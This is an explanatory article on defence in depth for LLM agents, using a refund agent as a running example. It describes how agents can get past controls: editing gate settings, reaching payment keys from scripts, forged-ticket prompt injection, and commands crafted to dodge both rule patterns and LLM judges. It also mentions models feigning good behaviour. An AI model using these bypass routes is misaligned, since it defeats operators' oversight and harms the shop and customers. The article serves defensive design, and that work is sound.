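# Layered defences for LLM agents and the independence of each control

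## What are the layers around an LLM agent, and when is one independent of another?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) with software that lets it use tools in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to a person and stops, an agent can read files, run programs, send messages and move money, and continue from one step to the next without a person choosing each one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent keeps state across turns, plans towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

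Mistakes by such a system can cost money and destroy files, so the companies that operate agents surround them with controls, which are mechanisms that limit, check or record what the agent does. A layer is one control in a stack of several, and security engineers call relying on the whole stack "defence in depth". The stack's value depends on how its layers relate to the agent and to each other. A monitor is no use if a misbehaving agent can switch it off, and a second reviewer is no use if it accepts every false claim that the first one accepted.

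### From tool call to effect

The model produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a piece of software, for example to refund 60 dollars on a given order. The harness, which is the program around the model, extracts the tool call from the model's output, sends it to the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. The model then produces more text, and the cycle repeats. The tool's effect is the change it makes outside the agent, such as moving money, deleting a file or delivering an email.

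Many controls sit between the tool call and its effect, because nothing outside the agent changes until the harness dispatches the call. After that, whether the effect can still be stopped depends on its kind. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the agent's host machine, distinguishes changes to stored state, which a staging area can hold until a check has passed, from effects on an outside party, which are irreversible once the message is sent.

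For example, an online shop might run a refund agent made up of a language model, a harness and four tools, which read customers' support tickets, issue refunds through a payment provider, send email and run Python code. The shop surrounds the agent with an order database, a gate on refunds, a daily refund budget, a sandbox for the Python code, a monitor, a log, and an employee who approves large refunds. Customers write the tickets, so a customer can try prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or tool result that the agent takes as an instruction. The agent can also go wrong without an attack, for example if the model misreads a ticket about one broken cup and refunds the whole dinner service.

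### What each layer does

The earliest layer is the developer's training of the model, which makes harmful tool calls less likely but not impossible. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes training as probabilistic enforcement. An input filter screens tickets and other text before the model reads them, for instance with a prompt-injection classifier.

A gate allows or refuses an action before it takes effect. It may be a rule layer, which applies fixed rules without a language model (for example, no refund above the price of the order), or a judge, a language model that reads the proposed action and returns a verdict. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own computer, has a policy engine that can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person. When it asks a person, human approval is the next layer. A budget limits the money, tokens (the units of text that models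 process), time or number of actions that the agent may use. It catches problems that a gate misses because the gate checks one action at a time, such as 400 refunds of $20 that are each within the rules.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. This limits the damage from code that a gate has let through. A monitor observes the agent's behaviour, often over many steps, and raises an alarm or triggers a stop. The log records tool calls, decisions and results. It stops nothing by itself, but some monitors rely on it, as do investigators later.

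*Before the Tool Call* argues for stacking four layers (training, a gate, a sandbox, and evaluation of finished runs) by considering what happens when each is removed. Without the gate, the sandbox still permits any wrong action that uses only allowed resources; a sandbox cannot distinguish a refund the shop owes from one it doesn't. Without the sandbox, nothing contains an action that the gate wrongly passed. Evaluation alone finds the problem only after the money has gone. Chu's single-author survey makes a stronger claim, stated as a theorem, that a control at one layer of the agent's architecture has no power to detect an attack confined to another. However, the theorem applies to a scheme whose seven layers are defined as having disjoint trust boundaries. These arguments, neither of which is a measurement, give a good reason to have several layers but leave open whether those layers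 will fail separately.

Many agents lack these layers. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of existing harnesses, found that 17% had no isolation and 31% used containers, a common form of sandbox. It also found that 40% kept no log of security events, and only 5% kept one that is hard to alter without detection.

### Where the principle comes from

Agents combine a language model with ordinary software, as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and they inherit ordinary software's security problems. Principles that engineers developed for older systems therefore apply to agents too. One of these, that a control must be independent of the thing it controls, comes from computer security and from process safety, the prevention of accidents in chemical plants.

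Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, dealt with users with different security clearances who shared a computer and could write their own programs for it. Machines of the time generally checked only the memory references of user programs, and the operating system mostly ran with the check suspended. The operating system had on the order of 100,000 instructions or more, and a flaw in any part of it could give a malicious user control. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a running program makes (to data, to another program, to a device) with a list of what its user may do. He required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run always, even for the operating system, and to be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct. He credited the concept to earlier work by Lampson,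 by Graham and Denning, and by others.

Keeping the mechanism small limits what security engineers call the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the control to hold. Anderson also warned that the mechanism only confines programs as they run. Somebody still has to supply the right list of authorisations, because even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce a wrong list.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Separation of privilege, which the paper traces to Needham, holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys. No single accident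 or deception then opens the lock, but this advantage is lost if one party holds both keys.

They also wanted refusal to be the default, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse too much, which people notice quickly, while a faulty rule that forbids tends to allow too much, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same reasoning supports a gate that fails closed, meaning that the action is refused if the gate is broken, absent or inconclusive.

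Process safety has a similar rule for preventing accidents. A chemical plant has a control system that keeps pressures and levels in range, and protective systems, such as relief valves and emergency shutdowns, in case the control system fails. AIChE's *Independent protection layer*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario before it causes harm, without being impaired by the event that started the scenario or by the action of any other layer. AIChE's *LOPA*, on layer of protection analysis, adds that a layer must be independent of the other layers' components. For example, a level controller and an overflow alarm that read the same sensor are not independent, because both fail when the sensor sticks.

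*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists sensors, wiring, power, physical space, maintenance procedures and personnel as things that protective systems tend to share. It recommends physically separating the systems and, to guard against systematic faults, using different technology, manufacturers or software. Independence also depends on the cause of the failure. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) rightly calls for it to be checked for each initiating event, because two devices that fail separately when a valve jams may fail together in a power cut.

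The two traditions guard against different dangers. One is Anderson's malicious user, who searches for a gap. The other is a plant fault, which has no aim but can disable several devices at once. An agent resembles the malicious user when it is under prompt injection and the fault when it misreads a ticket, so its controls have to meet both standards.

### Four senses of independence

Writers on agents use the word "independent" loosely. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes its four layers as independently deployable, meaning an operator can install any of them alone. In *Causality Laundering* (2026), each of four policy layers can independently deny a tool call, so one refusal is enough to block it. Neither usage settles whether two layers would survive the same failure, or whether the agent can interfere with them. We can settle these questions with four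 narrower senses of independence, which concern authority, evidence, path and failure.

A control is independent in authority when no sequence of the agent's tool calls can change its rules, its settings or whether it runs. Suppose the shop keeps the refund gate's 100-dollar limit in a settings file, and the Python tool runs under an account that can write to that file. A script could raise the limit to 10,000 dollars, and the gate would correctly enforce the new limit. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* runs in a separate process from the model, where the agent cannot modify the policy rules, and it chains its log entries together with cryptographic hashes so that later edits can be detected. An agent can also have indirect authority over a control. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that to know whether a person can access a file, one must ask whether he can change the list of those with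 access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that cannot write to the settings file can still change the limit if it can edit the script that generates the file.

A gate has to read the tool call, which the agent wrote, so its evidence is independent only if the agent did not also write what the gate compares the call with. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a guard at a door who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. The check is useless if the visitor supplies both. If the refund gate allows more than 100 dollars whenever the reason field reads "damaged in transit", it is checking one claim by the agent against another, because the model fills in that field. A damage report from the delivery company would be independent evidence, but the ticket would not, because the customer wrote it and may be the one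 steering the agent. The test therefore has to rule out evidence written by anyone who can put text in front of the model, as well as by the agent itself.

A control has independence of path when the agent cannot go round it. This is complete mediation applied to effects, meaning that every route to the protected effect passes through the gate. A route that does not is a bypass. The shop's gate may check every call to the refund tool and still leave a bypass. If Python code can read the payment provider's key, a script can request a refund directly from the provider, and the gate never runs. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) requires every interaction between model and world to pass through the harness, which is easier to specify than to build. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* is the sole proxy on the connection that carries tool calls under the Model Context Protocol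 (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The paper claims complete mediation only for that deployment. If one of the tools runs code with open network access, this kind of proxy intercepts the call that starts the script but none of the requests the script then makes. A diagram of the whole request flow makes this gap visible.

The last sense, independence of failure, is the hardest to establish. The control must not err on the same cases as the agent or the other controls. Suppose the shop adds a judge that is the same language model with a different prompt, reading the same ticket. A forged note from "the manager" that convinced the agent will quite likely convince the judge too, even though the agent cannot edit or bypass the judge. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* also places a judge model before high-risk tools, but beneath it adds isolation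 by the operating system, which works independently of the agent's language processing, so no wording of a ticket can change which files a process may open. HSE's advice to use different technology for different protective systems has the same purpose. The usual arithmetic for layered controls also assumes independent failure. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it fails to stop, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of several layers only on the condition that they fail independently. Layers that fail together can let through far more harmful actions than the multiplied rate predicts.

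### How the senses come apart

Several designs from 2026 are strong in one sense and weak in another. The evidence for each comes from the paper that proposes it, so the admitted weaknesses are perhaps more informative than the reported successes.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) studies an agent that manages files and keeps a memory of instructions. The model cannot verify from the memory's content alone whether a claim of authority in it is genuine, so the paper moves enforcement to an external monitor. That monitor rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 sandbox trials it removed no file outside the scope of a permission token. Yet files inside the scope were deleted in 31 of 42 "deputy" trials. (In security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own legitimate authority at someone else's prompting.) A valid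 signature is evidence of who sent a record, but not that anyone wanted the deletion. The paper also notes that because the checks are deterministic, the perfect scores show that the code works as designed and do not estimate how it would perform against new attacks.

A monitor's evidence can be unreliable even when the agent wrote none of it. The core of the monitor in *Agenra* (2026) is a compiled program whose functions have mathematical proofs, which is about as far as one can take Anderson's demand for a verifiable mechanism. But a compromised directory can still return a wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. The refund agent would then pass every check and send a customer's details to a stranger. *Kairos* acknowledges a similar limit in its own monitor, even though that monitor runs on every event in both directions. Whether an effect is authorised often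 depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on the principal's intent, which it cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only answer yes or no must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work or towards allowing attacks.

*ConfGuard* (2026) gives an example of two controls that have little reason to err together. It guards agents that plan machine maintenance by rejecting any tool call with a value that is physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine. Other monitors check where the value came from. According to the paper, the two kinds of control reject disjoint sets of calls, and an operator can run both. If the sets are literally disjoint, the two would never both reject the same bad call, so running both would cover more kinds of harm but provide no backup against any one of them.

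The same questions apply to people. The agent doesn't ordinarily control the employee who approves the shop's large refunds, but if the approval screen shows only the agent's summary of the ticket, the employee is relying on evidence the agent wrote. Approval can also fail when the evidence is good. HSE considers it typical for plant operators in a well-designed system to fail to act correctly on one demand in ten, and says exceptional care may reduce this to one in a hundred at best. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory sees a further limitation when the same operator both runs the process and guards it. An employee who wrote the agent's refund instructions and then approves its refunds is in that position.

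Controls that look separate on a list may also be parts of one program. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) groups approval gates, logging of every tool call, interruption hooks and session budgets in a single harness layer. If the shop builds all of them as functions of the same program, one crash or unauthorised edit removes them all. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that make payments, recommends enforcing spending policies at the signing or credential layer, away from the model. For the refund agent, this could be a daily limit that the payment provider applies to the key itself. The limit would still apply if the harness crashed, and it would cover refunds made by a Python script as well as those made through the refund tool. However, it would allow every fraudulent refund that fitted within the limit, because it checks only the amount.

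## How much does a second layer add if it fails on the same cases?

Suppose the shop's refund gate misses 10% of the refunds it should refuse, and a judge behind it also misses 10%. If the two layers miss independently, the judge misses a tenth of the bad refunds that get past the gate, so 1% get past both. This is the product rule, which multiplies the layers' miss rates (m₁ × m₂ × …) to get the joint miss rate.

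The doubtful step is the second "10%". The judge misses 10% of all bad refunds, but the only ones that depend on it are those that fooled the gate, and they may be unusual. The formula that always holds is

joint miss rate = (first layer's miss rate) × (second layer's miss rate on the cases the first one missed)

If the layers fail independently, the second factor is the judge's ordinary miss rate. If they fail on exactly the same refunds, it is 100%, and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so an operator can't use them to determine which case applies.

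A layer's miss rate depends on the type of attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through an example with assumed figures, in which the model, an input classifier and an output filter stop 60%, 70% and 50% of direct prompt injections. Multiplying their miss rates gives 6% of attacks getting through. But when the injection is in a retrieved document, adding the input classifier only cuts the attacker's success rate from 80% to 76%, because the classifier never sees the document.

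### A shared cause puts a floor under the stack

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for layers that sometimes fail together. A fraction β (beta) of each layer's failures comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and the rest occur independently. For two layers that each miss a share m of harmful actions,

joint miss rate = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

If m = 10% and β = 0.1, a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, which contributes 1% to the combined miss rate. Each layer has another 9% of misses of its own, and these coincide 0.81% of the time. The total is about 1.8%, nearly double the 1% that the product rule predicts. A third such layer reduces it to 1.07% and a fourth to 1.01%, where the product rule would give 0.1% and 0.01%. Adding more of these layers can't reduce the total below 1%, because the shared cause makes them all miss.

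In the shop, the shared cause could be a stale record. If a customer cancels half an order and the database still lists the full price, a gate and a judge that both look up that price will allow a refund that is too large, and so will a third control that reads the same record. If one layer used the payment provider's record instead, β would fall, and at β = 0.02 the floor would be 0.2%. Three layers would then jointly miss about 0.3%, a rate that no number of layers could reach at β = 0.1.

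The model takes β as given. Estimating it requires running the layers on the same cases and counting how often they miss together.

### One rule layer and four judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes such a count for gates on agent actions. It covers 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them labelled "block". The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a runtime gate that Yang also developed. The four judges are the general chat models GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, though the vendor's service substituted Opus 4.8 for Opus 5 in 50 of 112 batches. Each layer classified every action separately, so Yang could later calculate how any combination would have performed.

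The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and the Opus and Haiku judges each missed 10.5%. If the rule layer's misses were independent of Opus's, both would miss 1.4% of these actions, and the observed rate was 1.3% (7 of 560). If the two judges' misses were independent, both would miss 1.1%, but the observed rate was 5.2% (29 of 560).

Opus missed 59 actions. The rule layer also missed 7 of these (12%), close to its usual miss rate. Haiku missed 29 of them (49%), nearly five times its usual rate. In the beta-factor model, the results for Opus and Haiku correspond to a β of about 0.46.

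Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The formula follows from the product rule: n independent layers that each miss a share g would jointly miss gⁿ, and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. So the second judge added about a third of a layer. (The worked example with β = 0.1 comes to 1.74.)

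A count above 2 means that the layers missed fewer actions together than independence predicts. Here they missed 7 together, against a predicted 7.9, a difference well within chance. Complete overlap gives the lowest possible count, which is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates and higher if they don't. This minimum is 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus, but it can be much higher when one layer is far weaker than the other, so a count is hard to interpret without its minimum.

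Yang also reports results for larger stacks. These depend on how one treats "review", a verdict that sends the action to a person, so the table gives both versions.

| Stack | Joint misses of 560, if review counts as a catch | Joint misses of 560, if review counts as a miss | Equivalent layers, if review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 |
| the same, plus Sonnet | 26 | 32 | 1.46 |
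| the same, plus GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 | 1.65 |
| the same, plus the rule layer | 2 | 2 | 2.77 |

If review counts as a miss and the four judges' errors were independent, these miss rates would let less than one action in the whole set get past all four. In fact, 19 actions got past all four, and the rule layer caught 17 of those.

### How far the result holds

The large gap between the 5 and the 19 in the table comes from GPT-5.5, which answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the four judges, if "review" counts as a catch, and an ordinary 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions during the study, each time in favour of the judge that deferred most. The right choice depends on whether someone handles the escalations, and the study had no data on human reviewers. If the shop has an employee who reads escalated refunds,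 "review" is useful, though that employee is another layer with their own miss rate.

The study also didn't establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently, though it detected no dependence between them. Before collecting most of the judges' final verdicts, Yang set a test that required the odds ratio between two layers' misses to be within a factor of two of 1, the value for independence. None of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge passed, and three had too little data to pass even if the true ratio had been exactly 1. All four pairs passed a looser test based on correlation, but two judges whose misses were clearly related also passed it, so Yang discarded that test.

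The pooled figures may also overstate how much the rule layer adds. The 560 actions come from three collections, and 46 of the rule layer's 75 misses are in the smallest. The odds ratio between the rule layer's misses and Opus's is 0.86 over all 560 actions, but 2.18 when Yang compares actions only within the same collection. None of the four judges' within-collection odds ratios is statistically significant, but all are above 1. In the largest collection, the rule layer with one judge came to between 1.66 and 1.82 equivalent layers, compared with 1.24 to 1.46 for two judges. Adding the rule layer to a judge still adds more than a second judge does, but "two full layers" is probably an overestimate.

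All three collections came from Yang's own project, so a test on outside material is stronger evidence. On 558 risky code snippets from RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark, every layer missed most cases. Pairs that included the rule layer still did better than pairs of judges, but their misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

The difference between the two kinds of pair held when Yang repeated the collection with Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 5. With review counted as a miss, pairs of judges again came to 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, and pairs of a judge and the rule layer came to 1.88 to 2.18. However, the Sonnet judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 with review counted as a catch. Multiplying published miss rates is therefore unreliable for two reasons, because layers can miss the same cases and because the rates themselves change with the model version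 and the test conditions.

None of this involved an attacker who adapts to the defences. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can try to get past every layer at once by writing a command that matches none of them and adding text to it to mislead the judge. As Yang acknowledges, a count near 2 on a fixed set of actions gives no assurance against such an attacker.

### An independent layer can still be a poor one

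The collection with the 46 misses consists mainly of actions on cloud services, credentials and build systems, which the default rules don't cover. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the 87 actions it should have blocked there, compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections. Even if it fails independently of its partner, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the partner misses. The equivalent-layer count doesn't show this weakness because it divides out each layer's own miss rate.

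A layer's own miss rate also doesn't predict how much it will add. Yang tried an extra pack of cloud rules, which cut the rule layer's misses by 20% (counting review as a miss) but caught no action that a stack of three judges had missed. In the cloud collection, all four judges already caught every action that the extra rules newly caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, but it caught 9 actions that a trio of judges had missed, summed over the four possible trios. By the same count, the full rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22.

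The shop could make the same mistake. If it spends a month teaching the refund gate to recognise abusive tickets that the judge already refuses, the gate's score will improve but the shop's losses won't change. The shop would do better to start with the refunds that got past both controls.

### Why another vendor's judge adds little

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors differ in Yang's data. Pairing GPT-5.5 with one of the three Claude judges gave 1.34 to 1.44 equivalent layers, against 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with poor records, which may explain the small advantage. Yang then added a DeepSeek judge with full records, on 431 of the 560 actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, and the pairing with GPT-5.5 was the lowest.

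Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers an explanation. This single-author article concerns software pipelines in which language models write code, review it and attack it. It lists six things that two such components can share:

- training data
- model lineage, such as a common set of base weights
- training procedure and vendor
- the surrounding tools and prompts
- the method of checking
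- what the check compares the work against

Changing vendors addresses the third item and part of the second. Models from rival companies still learn from much the same public text and code. Yang's judges also all used one prompt template, so they shared the fourth item as well. A rule layer checks in a different way, which may be why it added so much more.

Better models may not solve the problem. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. Ghanem argues that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is also no longer independent of it, so the shop's employee should see the order and the ticket before the judge's opinion of them.

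A larger panel has the same trouble. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine LLM judges labelled about 1,000 items, and their errors were so similar that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independence predicts less than one item in total. (This count of votes uses the average correlation between the judges' errors, so it isn't comparable with Yang's count of layers.)

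### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and a majority vote decides the output. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not discuss the work with one another. On a million random inputs, several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis by the same team traced most of these shared failures to a few types of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

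In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They used the original specification and combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases and were then run on the million inputs. More than half of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agent products didn't prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different products, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

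Ron and colleagues could read the code and find the cause. Two of the fifteen launch conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle contains them when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Models from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for over half of the single-program average, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs. That is also the number of coincident failures within each of the three languages, so these are very probably the cases with the circle mistake. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group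 made, but not those that two of the three shared.

A broader study, less dependent on a single specification, found a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of completely correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain the product rule predicts for independent failures. That percentage fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model, so mixing models helped here, more clearly than it did for Yang's judges.

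A majority vote of three fails when two members are wrong, whereas a harmful action gets through a stack of gates only if every gate misses it. Shared failures matter in both, but the percentages from these experiments don't apply to a stack of gates.

### Hard cases and shared flaws

The circle mistake is a shared flaw that anyone can point to in the code. When two judges approve the same harmful command, there is no equivalent line to inspect. They may share a flaw, or the command may have been hard to recognise as harmful. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately built programs fail together, even if they share no flaw.

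Suppose that 80% of bad refunds are easy and each layer misses 2.5% of them, while 20% are hard and each layer misses 40%. Each layer's overall miss rate is again 10%. If the layers err independently within each group, both miss 0.06% of the easy refunds and 16% of the hard ones, or about 3.3% of all bad refunds. This is more than three times the 1% given by the product rule, and the only reason is that the same refunds are hard for both layers.

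Ghanem writes the general relation as

joint miss rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

where a and b are the two layers' chances of missing a particular case. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one layer also tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 2.25 percentage points. It would be negative if each layer were good at what the other found hard, and the joint miss rate would then be lower than the product rule predicts. This is the best reason for choosing layers of different kinds.

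Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap in the judges' misses came from difficulty. For each pair of judges, the study rated an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used for the rating and how review was counted. The range is wide because an action is only difficult relative to a particular set of layers. Including the rule layer in the rating lowered the share, since its misses are a weak indicator of what is hard for a language model. A better measure of difficulty might explain the remaining joint misses, so they aren't evidence of a shared flaw. Yang also tested whether encoded or indirect commands contributed to the overlap, and found that both judges in a pair missed them less often than they missed plain commands, though there were very few cases.

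*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) was similarly inconclusive. It tested seven safeguards around one chat model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some harmful requests succeed more easily than others whatever the defence, and this difference in difficulty accounted for 71% or 83% of the association between the safeguards' failures, depending on the statistical method. The study also ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards. The results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher one, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the overlap.

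Both papers conclude that operators should measure the assembled stack. Operators can do this without knowing why two layers fail together. They need a set of known bad actions and a record of each layer's verdict on every one, including later layers' verdicts on actions that an earlier layer would have stopped.

### Which training techniques share failure modes

No one can run this kind of count for failures that haven't happened yet, such as those of AI systems far more capable than today's. Dung and Mai therefore reasoned about which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making a model behave as intended.

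Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current practice: training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions: sudden jumps in capability, models that learn early to feign good behaviour, broad misbehaviour that emerges after further training on a narrow task, tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform, and good behaviour that fails to carry over to new situations. The last of these threatens six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses: debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

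This is a first attempt, which its authors describe as exploratory. It reports no measurements, and a shared vulnerability doesn't by itself give a joint failure rate. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, its table marks representation engineering as vulnerable to poor generalisation, but its discussion says that representation engineering doesn't share debate's weaknesses, among which it lists poor generalisation. The finding about the three techniques doesn't depend on that entry. If the finding is right, a developer who applies all three to the refund agent's model shouldn't multiply their failure rates, since one such condition could make them all fail.

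## How does a gate outside the agent decide on a tool call?

In Yang's experiment, each layer received a proposed action and returned a verdict. A gate in operation must also identify which agent is calling, determine what the call would change, find the rules that apply, and be able to stop the call.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does all of this. The gate is a proxy, a program that all traffic between the agent and the services behind its tools must pass through. The authors work at Redpanda, which runs a fuller version in production. They released a simplified version and tested it on simulated copies of two business record systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They didn't test it on payments, but the same steps apply to the shop's refund agent.

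Such a gate is necessary because a credential usually permits more than the job requires. An employee with access to the order database opens the orders she is working on, but an agent with the same access can read every order and feed the text into its own prompt. The database allows each request because the credential permits it.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer reports that a $60 teapot arrived broken, and the model produces a tool call that refunds $60 on the order.

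The platform running the agent attaches the agent's identity to the tool call, outside the arguments the model writes, and the gate uses that identity to select the rules. If the identity were an argument, a forged ticket could cause the model to enter the name of the finance team's agent, and the gate would apply that agent's looser rules.

A connector then translates the call into terms that rules can refer to: a principal (the refund agent), an action (refund), a resource (the order) and an amount ($60). The tool's name isn't enough, because if the shop has a general "update order" tool that can both correct a postcode and issue a full refund, a rule about tool names would have to allow both or neither. Somebody has to write this translation for every service, and the gate must refuse any operation the translation doesn't cover. Existing tools often provide little information to base it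 on. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their results.

Two sets of rules now apply. The owner policy comes from whoever is responsible for the data or the money, here the shop's finance manager. Only this policy can make a call eligible, and the gate refuses anything it doesn't cover. Say that it allows refunds up to the price paid and sends those above $100 to an employee. The agent policy comes from the team that builds the agent, and it can only narrow the owner's grant, for instance to orders from the last 30 days and to $80. If the team writes $500 instead, refunds above $100 still go to the employee, so a developer in a hurry can't give the agent more than the finance manager agreed to. In symbols,

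calls that run ⊆ (allowed by the owner policy) ∩ (allowed by the agent policy) ∩ (possible with the credential)

Millstone and colleagues prove that, in a precise model of their gate, the order of the rules makes no difference and the agent policy can never widen the owner's grant. The proof assumes that the platform supplies the right identity and that every call goes through the gate.

The gate permits, refuses or holds the call before anything reaches the payment provider. The $60 refund passes. If the agent policy didn't have the $80 limit, a $120 refund would wait for the employee's approval, and the gate would refuse it if the employee didn't respond by the deadline. Approval covers only the stored copy of the call, so the agent can't get $120 approved and then send $1,200. The released version can hold a call but can't send it on after approval. These rules apply to each refund separately,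 so limiting the day's total also requires a budget.

The gate holds the payment provider's key and uses it only for calls it has permitted. A Python script without the key can't request a refund directly from the provider, although there may be other ways around the gate. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, an article from a vendor of such gates, also argues that a narrowly scoped credential limits harm, but keeping it out of the agent's reach gives a stronger boundary.

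The provider's reply may contain the customer's card details, address and other orders. Before the reply enters the model's prompt, the gate removes the records and fields that the agent doesn't need and masks sensitive patterns in the remaining text. The agent then can't email a card number it never received or follow an instruction hidden in a removed field.

If the gate refuses a call, the agent receives only a failure message, without the rule or the reason, because those details could leak information. Suppose an attacker's ticket gets the agent to look up a named customer, and the gate replies "blocked: account under fraud investigation". No record has left the database, but the agent can now mention the investigation in an email. *Causality Laundering* takes its title from this kind of leak. Even a refusal without a reason reveals that the customer exists if the reply for a nonexistent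 customer is different, and an attacker can combine the replies to many such probes.

ARM, the monitor in that paper, therefore records each refused call and marks the next call as possibly influenced by it. It relies only on timing because nobody can trace the influence through the model, so it will also mark harmless calls. In an evaluation by the paper's sole author, ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simpler monitor that tracked only returned data missed them.

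Telling the agent too little can also hurt, because it may not know that it should carry on. *Kairos* sends a notice that the action didn't happen and that the rest of the user's task still stands, and credits this notice with recovering some of the work that agents under attack would otherwise abandon. The shop's gate can withhold the reason and still tell the agent that the lookup failed and that it should continue with the ticket.

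### What the gate achieved in tests

Millstone and colleagues ran 71 tasks with agents built on four models, three times each. Every agent in the main comparison had six data-handling rules in its prompt, and half of the runs also went through the gate. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if a protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. The failure rate was 57.6% without the gate and 0.2% with it. With each family of related tasks weighted equally, the gate reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

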